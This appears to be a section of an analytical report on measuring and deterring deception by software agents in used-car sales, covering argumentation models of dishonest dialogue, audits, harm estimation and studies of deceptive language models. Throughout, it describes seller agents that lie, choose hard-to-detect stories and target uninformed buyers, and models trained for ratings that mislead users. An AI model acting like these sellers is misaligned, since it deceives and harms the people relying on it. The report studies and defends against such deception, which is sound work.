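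A hearer without outside evidence can still ask questions. Aubry and Risch, in *Managing Deceitful Arguments with X-Logics*, describe a seller who recommends a brand of scooter because scooters can slip past traffic jams. The customer answers that any scooter would do that. The seller knows this is true but denies it to protect the sale. The seller's commitment store now contains two incompatible reasons, and the customer can detect the lie by checking it for contradictions.

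Comparing a speaker's statements exposes a lie only if the speaker contradicts itself. A liar that keeps a separate set of false justifications for each hearer can avoid this by checking every new answer against the earlier ones. A contradiction also proves only that at least one of the statements is false, not which one or whether the speaker knew.

In Takahashi and Yokohama's *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues* (2017), each agent has its own argumentation framework and a prediction of the other agent's. The hearer can use a special move to accuse the speaker of using one argument while hiding another that defeats it. The speaker must immediately give an excuse, which is an argument that defeats the supposedly hidden one. A speaker with no excuse counts as dishonest, even if it was honest.

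An argument is dishonest in this model if the speaker's own framework does not accept it, and suspicious if the hearer's prediction of that framework does not accept it. An argument can be either without being the other. Takahashi and Yokohama illustrate this with Alice, who wants Bob to apply to the same laboratory as her. She says that its head, Professor Charlie, is generous. Bob dislikes strict professors and accuses her of hiding that Charlie is strict. The dialogue can then go three ways:

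- Alice says that Charlie is not strict, because he gave her an excellent grade for a mediocre report. Bob has heard that some students failed, and accuses her of hiding that too. She has no answer, so Bob has caught her.
- Alice admits that Charlie is strict but says that he can help Bob's career. This is honest, and Bob's suspicion disappears.
- Alice begins as in the first version, but then says that the failures are only a rumour and that a notice board showed everyone had passed. She knows of an argument against this too, but Bob does not, so her dishonest excuses clear her.

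Takahashi and Yokohama prove that a speaker who has made an honest argument can always answer a suspicion with an honest excuse. The proof assumes that the hearer never believes the speaker has an argument that the speaker lacks. If a buyer wrongly believes that an honest seller has read an accident report, the seller may have no answer and count as a liar. Takahashi and Yokohama leave open what happens without this assumption.

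They also give a condition under which a speaker can clear a suspicious argument, for frameworks that form a tree with the disputed claim at its root. The speaker needs at least one plan of replies that covers every objection left unanswered in the hearer's picture of the speaker. The replies can be dishonest. If the buyer has noticed only the paint, the seller agent has one objection to cover, and the invented scratch covers it. If the buyer has also heard about the garage's invoice, the seller needs another story, such as that the invoice belongs to a different car, and a further one if the buyer knows something that contradicts that. A well-informed buyer therefore improves p most when it can contradict the excuses as well as the original claim.

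To make the accusation, the buyer must know the hidden argument and have reason to think that the seller knows it too. A buyer that learns of the collision from a neighbour can refute the denial, but cannot make this accusation unless it believes that the seller had also heard about it.

### A simulation of dishonest dialogues

Kokusho and Takahashi, in *Evaluation of Dishonest Argumentation based on an Opponent Model* (2018), tested the model by simulation. They used five trees of arguments, each with fewer than 20 arguments and five to seven branch ends. One agent knew the whole tree and the other knew about half of it. Only one agent began with a prediction of the other's arguments. This gave four combinations of starting knowledge, with 50 cases of each. Kokusho and Takahashi simulated every possible dialogue in each case and called the persuader dominant if it won at least as many dialogues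 as it lost.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the persuader was dominant, with both agents free to pass at any time.

| Who knows the whole tree | Who begins with a prediction | Only the hearer may be dishonest | Both may be dishonest | Only the persuader may be dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | Persuader | 32 | 36 | 36 |
| Hearer | Hearer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Persuader | Hearer | 60 | 62 | 62 |
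| Hearer | Persuader | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Allowing the persuader to be dishonest made it dominant in two more cases out of 50 in the first row, one more in the third, and none in the others. Kokusho and Takahashi found no significant difference between honest and dishonest play. In some cases, however, a persuader could win only if allowed to be dishonest, because the extra arguments gave it more chances to expose the hearer's dishonesty.

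The starting knowledge seems to matter more, but its effect is puzzling. A persuader that knew the whole tree did better without a prediction of the hearer's arguments than with one. Kokusho and Takahashi attribute this to differences in the form of the hearers' frameworks. They could not identify a relationship between the agents' initial frameworks and the result, and they leave open whether one exists. The simulation used only five trees, all small and free of loops, so it could easily have missed one. A designer therefore cannot yet estimate the chance that a lie will succeed from what the two agents know.

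The simulation also shows how much a measured recognition rate depends on which dialogues are counted. In one case, when both agents could pass freely, the persuader exposed the hearer's dishonesty in 22 of about 1,100 legal dialogues (2.0%). Under one set of stricter rules on passing and ending the dialogue, it did so in 12 of about 48 (25%). The percentage rose even though there were fewer exposures, because the stricter rules allowed far fewer dialogues. Neither percentage is an estimate of p, because real agents do not choose among all legal dialogues with equal probability.

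Kokusho and Takahashi point out that an agent gains by presenting an objection as an accusation whenever it can, because an opponent that cannot answer an accusation loses immediately. A platform that adopted this rule would encourage buyers to accuse honest sellers as well.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Evidence that the car had crashed does not show that the seller knew about it. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, classify what a hearer can conclude when it believes one thing and the speaker says the opposite. The conclusion depends on what the hearer thinks the speaker believes, and on whether the speaker has an ulterior motive, a goal that overrides the usual aim of saying what one believes.

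| What the hearer thinks the speaker believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker knows that the statement is false | Lying | A slip of the tongue |
| The speaker does not know either way | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| The speaker believes the statement | Misleading with the truth | False belief |

Their example is an office worker who says a colleague won promotion by flattering the boss. A listener who thinks the colleague earned it might correct a speaker who is mistaken. If the speaker is lying, the listener would do better to ask what the speaker hopes to gain. Isaac and Bridewell add a fourth kind of deception, pandering, in which the speaker says whatever will please the listener.

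In a used car sale, motive does little to distinguish a lie from a sincere mistake, because a mistaken seller also gains 2,000 if the buyer believes the denial. The judge has to rely on signs of what the seller believed, such as whether the seller agent had opened the garage's invoice. A platform could therefore raise the third factor by requiring agents to log the documents they read. If the log raised that factor from 0.625 to 1, p would rise to 0.32 and the necessary penalty would fall from 8,000 to 4,250. The log would also have to cover what the owner knew, or owners would withhold compromising documents from their agents.

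A hearer can also compare what a speaker says with a model of what the speaker believes. In *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (2019), the hearer works out which arguments stand from only the public announcements, and which stand in its model of the speaker's own reasoning. If the speaker announces arguments that its own reasoning should reject, the hearer has a reason to suspect deception. But the speaker may simply not have settled its beliefs, and the paper warns that distinguishing this from faking "is not trivial". The comparison also depends on how accurate the hearer's model is.

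Judges who rely only on a speaker's words and manner do little better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, a 2006 review by the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined results from 24,483 people judging lies and truths without special aids or training. On average they classified 54% of statements correctly, recognising 47% of the lies but also mistaking 39% of the true statements for lies.

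The false accusations make a recognition rate of 47% useless as a basis for penalties, even though it is much higher than the 20% in the car sale. With p = 0.47 and q = 0.39, deterring the lie would take a penalty of 13,250, but honest sellers whose sale is worth 500 would leave if the penalty exceeded about 1,280. An arbitrator who relied on impressions from interviewing the seller would do more harm than one who acted only on documents, even though the second would catch fewer lies.

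Speakers may not realise how hard their lies are to spot. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More*, asked people to record true and false video messages about news events. The senders wrongly expected their true messages to be more believable than their lies. Most of those who had to persuade someone told the truth even when they had a financial incentive to lie. People who overestimate how unconvincing their lies seem may also overestimate the separate risk of getting caught, and a smaller penalty would then deter them. A software agent that has learned from thousands of sales how often buyers object does not make this mistake, so it lacks that extra deterrent.

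### Lies that leave no record

A platform cannot work out p from its own records, because a lie that nobody recognises looks like an honest statement. Suppose arbitrators find ten lies in 1,000 sales. Sellers may have told 20 lies, of which buyers recognised half, or 200, of which buyers recognised one in 20. The necessary penalty is 2,000 in the first case and 38,000 in the second.

Speakers also choose their lies with the risk in mind. Suppose the seller agent could admit that the door is new but say that rust had ruined the old one. This would add only 1,500 to the price, but the mismatched paint fits the story, so p is only 0.05. If a seller that is caught only has to return the gain, the seller chooses the flat denial, which earns 1,600 on average against 1,425 for the rust story. With any added penalty above about 1,170, the rust story earns more. At a penalty of 8,000, the denial earns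 nothing on average and the rust story still earns 1,025. A platform that had measured p at 0.2 by studying flat denials would then face a lie with a p of 0.05, and would need a penalty of 28,500 to deter it.

If penalties make lies rare, buyers also gain less from checking cars, so they check fewer and the first factor falls. If the platform publishes what buyers look at, as well as how often they recognise lies, it tells liars what to avoid lying about.

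Better detection may even lead to more lies. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study a receiver who detects each lie with some probability and a sender who commits in advance to a rule for when to lie. They find that the sender lies more as that probability rises. An earlier version of the paper adds that improving weak detection changes neither side's payoff, but once detection is strong enough, further improvements help the receiver and hurt the sender.

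Suppose, for example, that 300 of every 1,000 cars in a market are sound, and a buyer will take a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. A dealer's software calls crashed cars sound at a fixed, publicly known rate.

| Share of lies that buyers detect | Crashed cars called sound | Lies detected | Lies that get through | Cars sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 375 | 75 | 300 | 600 |
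| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |

In each row, a car that the dealer calls sound and that raises no alarm is sound exactly half the time, so the buyer is just willing to buy it. The dealer replaces every detected lie with another one, and runs out of crashed cars to lie about only when buyers detect more than four lies in seven. Before then, the number of detected lies rises from 75 to 300, which a platform might take for great progress, although buyers are no better off.

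The result depends on the dealer committing to a policy. A private seller with one car decides what to say after learning its history, and has no other cars across which to spread lies. The dealer in this example also loses only the sale when a lie is detected. A penalty of 8,000 would make each extra lie expensive.

People may not behave as the theory predicts. *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, by Samad and Rentschler, reports an experiment in which a device flagged some false messages. Senders did not lie more often with the device than without it, which Samad and Rentschler consider consistent with an aversion to lying.

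Even a platform with a complete record of inspections would have a biased sample, because buyers inspect some kinds of claims more than others. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) models a receiver who can pay to inspect a claim. In the receiver's best outcome, senders with the best goods make precise, true claims and senders with the worst goods copy them, so the receiver inspects these claims at random. Senders with middling goods make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects. The recognition rate for a precise claim such as "never been in an accident" is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a vague one such as "well looked after".

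### Learning what hearers know from past dialogues

An opponent model is an agent's estimate of what the other party knows, believes and will say. Researchers developed these models mainly to help agents choose persuasive arguments. A platform can use the same methods to estimate how many buyers have evidence against a claim, and a dishonest seller can use them to pick out the buyers that have none.

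*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) describes three kinds of opponent model. The simplest is a single description of what the opponent knows, including its beliefs about the agent. The second assigns probabilities to several such descriptions. The third adds arguments that the agent does not know but suspects the opponent might have. In tests, the richer models improved an agent's performance.

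For the car sale, a model of the second kind might assign a probability of 0.6 to the buyer knowing nothing, 0.3 to the buyer having noticed the paint, and 0.1 to the buyer having heard from the garage. The last two add up to the 0.4 in the chain. The third kind of model also allows for evidence that the designer has not thought of, such as a passer-by's photograph of the wreck, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

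In *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, Hadjinikolis and colleagues (2013) use an agent's past dialogues to add arguments to its model of an opponent that are likely to go with those already there. If buyers who mention the paint often go on to mention uneven gaps around the door, a new buyer who mentions the paint probably knows about the gaps too. The time needed to calculate these likelihoods exactly grows exponentially with the amount of related information, so they use random sampling to approximate them.

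The method needs a large archive of dialogues with similar buyers, and the archive contains only what people chose to say. A buyer that saw the paint and left without comment looks the same in the archive as one that noticed nothing. If many buyers leave silently, the model underestimates how many have evidence. It could also overestimate that number if the platform keeps transcripts only of disputed sales, where buyers had more evidence than usual.

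Updating a model during a dialogue does not necessarily correct it. Black and Hunter (2015), in *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues*, compared three persuaders that present the same statements in the same order:

- An exhaustive persuader continues until it has convinced the responder or has nothing left to say.
- A basic persuader adds its own statements to its model of the responder, and gives up when the model implies that it cannot win.
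- A smart persuader does the same, but also discards any possibility that the responder's reactions contradict.

If the responder's real knowledge is among the possibilities in the initial model, all three persuaders succeed or fail together, though the smart persuader may recognise sooner that it cannot win. If the real knowledge is missing, the smart persuader can do worst. In one example, it starts with three possibilities, all of them wrong. Its first statement fails to convince the responder, which rules out two. It cannot win if the third is true, so it gives up. The other two persuaders go on to make the statement it would have made next, and win.

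The same error could mislead a platform. If its model of buyers leaves out the possibility that some know the garage, updating will not add it, and the platform will interpret those buyers' behaviour using only the possibilities it already has. Black and Hunter also assume that the responder reacts honestly, but a buyer who is bargaining may pretend to be unconvinced.

A platform can also ask people directly how strongly they believe particular arguments. *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* models crowdsourced answers with beta distributions, which cover values between 0 and 1 and have two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as α and β grow, so it represents both the average belief and the uncertainty of the estimate. Separate distributions can describe different groups.

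Differences between groups of buyers matter because a seller can often tell which group a buyer belongs to. Suppose a survey finds that 16 of 20 trade dealers would discover evidence of the collision, compared with 24 of 80 private buyers. Together that is 40 in 100, which is the 0.4 in the chain. If the other two factors are the same for everyone, p is 0.4 for dealers and 0.15 for private buyers. Deterring a seller that lies only to private buyers would require a penalty of about 11,300. With a penalty of 8,000, the seller would earn 500 on average. Surveys are also biased, since people who say they would check the paint may not do so when looking at a car they like.

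### Simulating the whole chain

A designer can combine these estimates by simulating dialogues between a lying seller, many different buyers and a judge, and counting how often the judge finds a lie. The simulation requires an argumentation framework for each agent, rules for choosing moves, and a standard of proof for the judge. It harms no real buyers, and the designer can vary one assumption at a time to see which ones matter.

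A simulation can give a precise but wrong estimate of p. After 10,000 simulated sales, the sampling error in an estimate of 0.2 would be less than 0.01. But if the designer assumed that 40% of buyers have evidence and only 20% of real buyers do, the true p is 0.1, and running more simulations will not reveal the error. Human buyers may also reason differently from simulated ones. *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* avoids using formal rules of acceptability to predict whom an argument will convince, citing studies in which such rules performed poorly with people. Simulation is therefore better for comparing protocols, or for finding which factor to measure first, than for setting the amount of a penalty.

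### Testing with known lies

An audit measures p more directly. The platform has some sellers make statements it knows are false, without telling the buyers or judges which statements these are. It counts how many of these lies end in a finding of lying, then reverses the sales and compensates the buyers.

Suppose buyers and judges recognise 6 of 30 such lies. The estimate of p is 0.2, but with only 30 lies the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.39. If p were at the lower limit, the chance of recognising six or more lies would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the chance of recognising six or fewer would be 2.5%. The penalty needed to deter a lie that gains 2,000 is about 24,000 at the lower limit and about 3,200 at the upper one.

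The highest penalty, 24,000, would be safe only if there were no false accusations. With q = 0.05, it would cost honest sellers 1,200 on average, and those whose sale was worth 500 would leave. The middle penalty, 8,000, might not deter lying, because if p is really at the lower limit, the lie would still earn about 1,230 on average.

The wide interval is a problem mainly because some sellers know more than the platform about how likely their own lie is to come out. A seller that cares only about its average profit acts on its average estimate of p. If it knew only the audit result and had considered every value of p equally likely beforehand, its estimate would follow a beta distribution with α = 7 and β = 25. The mean is 7/32, or about 0.22, so a penalty of about 7,100 would be enough to deter it.

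A larger audit narrows the range slowly, because auditing ten times as many lies makes the interval for p only about a third as wide. If buyers and judges recognised 60 of 300 lies, the interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.25, and the corresponding penalty from about 10,800 to 6,000.

The platform can learn more from the same 30 lies by recording what happened at each step. Suppose 12 buyers found evidence, 10 of them complained, and the judges recognised 6 lies. Most of the unrecognised lies then never led to a complaint, so better access to repair records would help more than better judges. The audit should also record what kind of lie each seller told. Suppose ten of the lies concerned damage that left visible traces, and buyers and judges recognised five of these but only one of the other 20. The average is still 0.2, but a sensible liar will lie about damage that leaves no trace,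 where the estimate is 0.05 and the interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.25. For a gain of 2,000, the penalty needed to deter such a lie could therefore be anywhere from 6,000 to more than a million.

Measuring q requires test cases with honest sellers too, and often many more of them. When p was 0.2, whether any penalty could deter liars without driving honest sellers away depended on whether q was 0.05 or 0.04. To estimate a q of about 0.05 to within half a percentage point, the platform would need around 7,300 honest statements.

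An audit's accuracy also depends on how realistic its lies are. A tester following a script has less reason to invent a good excuse than a seller with 2,000 at stake, and may be easier to catch. Buyers who hear about the audits may become more suspicious, which raises p during the test and perhaps q as well.

The platform can audit real sales instead of scripting lies. It inspects a random sample of cars after the sale, finds the false histories, and checks how many of them buyers and judges had already recognised as lies. If inspectors find 25 lies and buyers and judges had already recognised 5 of them, the estimate of p is again 0.2. The audit measures lies that sellers chose to tell, but inspectors will miss some, probably the same well-hidden ones that buyers miss. If inspectors find only 80% of the lies, and buyers recognised none of the rest, the sample contained about 31 lies, so p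 is 0.16 and the necessary penalty is 10,500. The inspectors also have to separate lies from honest mistakes, as in the third step of the chain.

Sellers change their lies when penalties change, so the platform has to repeat the audit after setting the penalty. The scripted lies should then include the new stories that inspectors have found in real sales, such as the rusted door.

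## What a lie damages, and how to put a figure on it

An audit can measure how often buyers and judges recognise a lie, but not how much damage the lie does. The buyer makes a worse decision, other people who rely on the same claim may lose money too, and the seller loses credibility if the lie comes out. The first two losses make up the harm, H. The third falls on the liar and discourages lying, so it belongs with the penalty, F.

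### Lies that do no harm and true statements that do

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying, deception and damage separately:

- A message is a lie if the speaker believes that its accepted meaning is false.
- It is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message that would have left the hearer with beliefs closer to the truth.
- It is damaging if another message would have led the hearer to a decision with a better result for the hearer.

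Under these definitions, a lie can be harmless. Suppose every seller describes a car as one grade better than it is, and buyers know this. A seller who calls a good car "excellent" has lied, but buyers correctly take the car to be good and pay accordingly. Such expected exaggeration is sometimes called puffery. In this market, a seller who truthfully called the car "good" would mislead buyers into thinking it was only fair. A lie also does no damage to a buyer who ignores it, such as one who bases every offer on a mechanic's report alone.

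A true statement can deceive. Suppose a buyer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the car has been in a crash. The seller says truthfully that the service record lists no crash repair, and the buyer's estimate falls to 10%. Admitting the crash would have raised the estimate to 100%, so the true statement was deceptive. If the buyer then pays too much, the statement was also damaging.

Sobel compares a message with the other messages the speaker could have sent, not with what the hearer believed beforehand. If the seller mentions only that the door is new, the buyer's estimate of the chance that the car has crashed might rise from 30% to 50%. That is closer to the truth, but the statement is still deceptive because the seller could have admitted the crash.

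The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, which Sobel discusses, set a narrower test. A practice counts as deceptive only if it misleads, would mislead a consumer acting reasonably, and materially affects the consumer. A platform could use similar conditions to decide who receives compensation, and still penalise lies that fail.

### What the buyer loses

Suppose the buyer values the damaged car at 8,500. Knowing the truth, the buyer would have paid 8,000 and been 500 better off. Believing the denial, the buyer pays 10,000 and is 1,500 worse off. The harm is the difference between the two results:

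H = (8,500 − 8,000) − (8,500 − 10,000) = 2,000.

This figure depends on the assumptions that the seller would otherwise have admitted the collision and that the buyer would still have bought the car.

| What would have happened without the lie | Buyer's result | H |
|---|---|---|
| The seller admits the collision and the buyer pays 8,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| The seller admits it and the buyer buys nothing | 0 | 1,500 |
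| The seller admits it and the buyer finds a better deal elsewhere | 800 | 2,300 |
| The seller says nothing about accidents and the buyer pays 9,000 | −500 | 1,000 |

The choice among the first three rows depends on the buyer's situation, but the choice between an admission and silence depends on what the seller owed the buyer. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) illustrates this with Alice, who does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. She has done him no harm if we would not expect her to give them, but if she was obliged to, we should compare Bob's situation with one in which he has the clubs. A platform can make an admission the point of comparison in every case by requiring sellers to disclose every collision they know about.

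The figure also depends on what happens after the sale. Suppose that in 70% of cases the buyer keeps the car and overpays by 2,000. In 20% the buyer soon discovers the lie, returns the car and loses only 100 in wasted time and travel, and in 10% the repaired door fails and the total loss is 3,000. The average harm is then 1,400 + 20 + 300 = 1,720.

A designer may also want a damage value for a statement that nobody has checked yet. If there is a 0.3 chance that the statement is false, and a false one costs the buyer 2,000, the expected harm is 0.3 × 2,000 = 600. A buyer who cares only about the average result should therefore pay up to 600 for an inspection that always reveals the truth. Once someone has shown that the statement was false, compensation should be based on the full loss of 2,000, because there is no longer any doubt to discount for.

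### Losses that reach other people

If the buyer resells the car for 10,000 and repeats the denial in good faith, the first buyer recovers the overpayment and the second buyer bears it. The total loss is still 2,000, so a designer who added up the overpayments at every sale would overstate the harm.

Losses add up when several people rely on the claim at once. A lender might accept the car as security for a loan of 10,000. If one borrower in 20 defaults and the car then fetches only 8,000, the lender's expected loss is 100, on top of the buyer's own loss.

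Honest sellers can lose as well. Suppose 70 of 100 sellers have sound cars and 30 have crashed ones, and 12 of the 30 deny the crash. Buyers know these numbers but can't tell which denials are false. Of the 82 cars whose sellers deny a crash, 70 are sound, so buyers offer about 9,707 for each instead of 10,000. The 12 liars each gain about 1,707 and the 70 honest sellers each lose about 293, so the liars' total gain equals the honest sellers' total loss, roughly 20,500.

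In this market, 12 buyers have overpaid by 1,707 each, even though buyers break even on average. A designer who looked only at the average loss would put the harm at zero. Sobel points out that a rational hearer can be right on average about how often speakers deceive and still make a worse decision in a particular case.

### Rerunning the dialogue without the lie

With software agents, a designer can test what would have happened by running the dialogue again. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), an overview of such methods, gives the basic formula. If U(τ) is the value of the original run and U(τ without e) is its value after someone deletes or neutralises event e, the effect of e is

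ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e).

If U is the buyer's result, ΔU is negative for a harmful lie, and H is the size of ΔU. One method in the overview keeps the conversation fixed up to a chosen message, replaces that message with alternatives and compares what follows. This suits the car sale better than deleting the message because the designer can replace the denial with an admission.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool that finds which step of a language-model agent's run caused a failure. The tool restores the exact situation before a step, changes the step or lets the model choose again, and runs the rest many times, because models can respond differently to the same input. Asking a language model to pick out the responsible step from the transcript works badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites.

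To measure the harm of a lie, the designer has to force the seller agent to admit the collision, not let the model choose again. A dishonest seller would probably deny the collision again, and the lie would seem to make little difference. Rerunning the dialogue from too early a step can also mislead, because it redraws everything after that step. If the designer starts again from the greeting, the seller may happen to admit the collision later, and the greeting will appear to have caused the harm. Shah's tool therefore searches for the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the result.

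Suppose the designer reruns the sale 100 times with an admission in place of the lie. The buyer agent pays 8,000 in 60 runs, pays 8,400 in 10 and buys nothing in 30. Its average result is 310, compared with −1,500 after the lie, so H, the difference, is 1,810. The sampling error is only about 23, but as with other simulations, the estimate may be wrong for human buyers. Shah tested the method on artificial cases with known causes and excluded tools with real side effects.

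### When either of two lies would have been enough

Rerunning the dialogue without one statement fails to measure the harm that statement did when another would have had the same effect. Suppose the seller answers the buyer's remark about the paint with two lies, the story about the scratch and a claim that a mechanic looked behind the door last month and found no damage. Either alone would have persuaded the buyer to pay 10,000. If the designer removes either one, the other still persuades the buyer, so each seems to have done no harm. Yet without either, the buyer would have paid 8,000.

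*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses a similar problem with Batman, who dies of a heart attack when something else was about to kill him. A simple comparison of what happens with and without the heart attack implies that it did him no harm. The paper's definition of harm requires that the event caused the outcome, in a formal sense that allows for backup causes, and that the outcome is worse than a default. A lie can be harmful under such a definition even if removing it changes nothing. The definition does not specify how to divide 2,000 between two lies.

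If one seller told both lies, there may be no need to divide the damage between them. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) defines several ways to measure the joint effect of a set of arguments. The simplest is to remove the whole set at once and see what changes. Removing both lies lowers the price by 2,000, so the seller owes that amount.

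If different people told the lies, for instance if the mechanic was real and lied too, the damage has to be divided between them. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total according to average contribution. We add the lies one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one adds. Here, whichever lie comes first adds 2,000 and the other adds nothing. Each lie comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a share of 1,000.

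The method also works when a deception needs both lies, for example if the buyer would believe the scratch story only if it included the name of an invented workshop.

| How the lies work | Effect of removing one lie | Sum of the two effects | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1,000 each |
| Both are necessary | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 each |

Shah tested the second case on an artificial run with three steps, in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third. They added up to 0.909, compared with the correct total of 0.91.

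*Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) shows a general conflict between the two methods, removal and the Shapley value. It studies arguments that have strengths between 0 and 1 and support or attack one another without loops. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporting arguments, each with a strength of 0.8. Under one of the rules the paper examines, the claim rises to 0.98 with both supporters and 0.90 with only one. Removing one supporter therefore lowers the claim's strength by 0.08, although the two together raised it by 0.48. The Shapley value gives each supporter 0.24. Of the four measures compared, only the Shapley value always accounts for the whole change, and only removal always shows what would happen without a given argument.

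Shapley shares depend on which statements the designer includes. Suppose the buyer would have paid 10,000 only after hearing both the true statement that the service record was clean and at least one of the two lies. If the calculation includes all three statements, the true one receives two thirds of the harm, or about 1,333, and each lie receives about 333. The designer can avoid this by treating true statements as given and dividing the harm only among the false ones. But if the seller mentioned the clean record to mislead the buyer, this method leaves the seller unpenalized for that half-truth.

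Sellers can also abuse the shares. If any one of four invented stories would have convinced the buyer, each gets a 500 share of the 2,000 harm. A seller caught in one of them would pay only a quarter of the harm, and could reduce that share further by inventing more stories. The platform should therefore make a seller liable for the full 2,000 once anyone proves one of the lies, and use the shares only to divide that sum between speakers.

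*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) assigns credit and blame to individual messages as well as to agents. After each agent receives its Shapley share, a judge labels each of its messages as supporting or opposing the agent's overall effect. If that effect is harmful, the messages that support it receive the largest penalties and those that oppose it receive a reward. A seller could recover part of a penalty by volunteering a damaging fact, although the amount would depend on how well the judge labels messages.

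### Measuring what the hearer believes or does

Instead of constructing an alternative dialogue, a designer can measure how far the buyer's beliefs moved from the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, call this belief misalignment. They list k facts that matter to the hearer and record each as 1 if true and 0 if false. A language model estimates the hearer's belief in each fact before and after the dialogue. If φ is the list of facts, b₀ and bₙ are the beliefs before and after, and n is the number of things the speaker said, the measure is

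(‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)/n,

where ‖ ‖ adds up the distances for all the facts. A positive result means that the hearer ended up further from the truth.

Language models held dialogues in which they showed a house, gave nutrition advice, asked for a donation or divided a set of items. Twenty people then rated how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings. The next best measure, how much the hearer's beliefs changed in any direction, had a correlation of 0.738, and a count of false statements had one of 0.609. With 60 dialogues, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.788 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment's lead over the second measure could be due to chance.

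The ratings were of deceptiveness, not harm, and a designer needs to distinguish the two. Suppose the car has crashed but its mileage is genuine. During the dialogue, the buyer's belief that it has never crashed rises from 0.7 to 0.95, which is 0.25 further from the truth. The buyer's belief in the mileage rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which is 0.3 closer. Overall, the measure shows an improvement, although the buyer is about to overpay by 2,000. Weighting each fact by its effect on the price would correct this. Dividing by n is another weakness if the measure determines a penalty, because a seller can halve the result by talking twice as long.

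Abdulhai and colleagues also used the measure as a penalty in training. In the house dialogues, misalignment was 0.49 for an ordinary instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B, a small model, and 0.11 for the version they trained with the penalty. Their version also scored lower on task success, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

A platform with many completed sales can measure a lie's damage by how much worse it makes buyers' decisions, without measuring their beliefs. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated marketplace where people could see only product prices and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. They recorded how good each person's choice turned out to be and used regression to estimate how much worse it was when the assistant's answer contained each of four kinds of misleading language. They did this before and after training the assistant to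 earn high user ratings.

| Type of language | Effect before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|
| True but misleading statements | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Claims without evidence | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Vague qualifiers | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The last three figures for vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric are too close to zero to show a clear effect. After training, true but misleading statements did the most damage, so a platform that recorded harm only for false statements would have missed the most damaging kind. The models were small and are now old, and the figures don't measure harm in money. The regression also can't fully separate the effect of a statement from the effect of the circumstances that prompt it. An assistant has more reason to mislead when a product has a flaw, and the flaw itself may account for some of the loss.

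### What lost credibility is worth

A dealer caught lying may earn less from every later sale. Suppose the dealer sells one car a month and distrustful buyers pay 200 less for each. To value this loss, we discount later months by a factor δ, so that 1 next month is worth δ today. If the distrust never fades, the total is

200 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 200δ/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.95 this loss comes to 3,800. If a liar must lose 8,000 on top of returning the gain, the platform's own penalty could be 4,200, provided every finding becomes public. But the estimate is sensitive to δ, falling to 1,800 at δ = 0.9 and rising to 19,800 at δ = 0.99. If buyers forget after 12 months, the loss at δ = 0.95 is only about 1,750.

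The damage may also depend on the type of dishonesty. The philosopher Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that lying damages credibility most, bullshit less and misleading with true statements least. Buyers who were misled only by what a seller implied can still trust the seller's direct answer to a direct question. A seller caught bullshitting has at least not shown a willingness to say what they believe is false. After a lie, buyers can trust neither what the seller says nor what the seller implies. If Webber is right, reputation does least to deter true but misleading statements, the kind that harmed users most in Liang and colleagues' trained models.

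Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, calculates how much a reputation can be worth to someone who wants to exploit it. A patient dealer meets a new buyer in each period, and every buyer can see what the dealer said about earlier cars and what condition they were really in. A share s of the cars is sound, with s below one half. A sale is worth 1 to the dealer, and each lie costs the dealer c, an inner reluctance that buyers cannot observe. All they know is that it could be as high as some value m, which is below 1. The most that a very patient dealer can average per period is

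s × [1 + (m − c)/(2s + m(1 − 2s))].

If buyers know the dealer's reluctance exactly, m equals c and the formula gives s, which is what an honest dealer would earn by selling only the sound cars. Lying then brings no long-run advantage. Suppose instead that s is 0.3, the dealer is a software agent with no reluctance, and buyers think its reluctance could be as high as 0.8. The maximum rises from 0.30 to about 0.56. If a sale is worth 2,000, the dealer gains up to about 520 per period because buyers think it might be honest.

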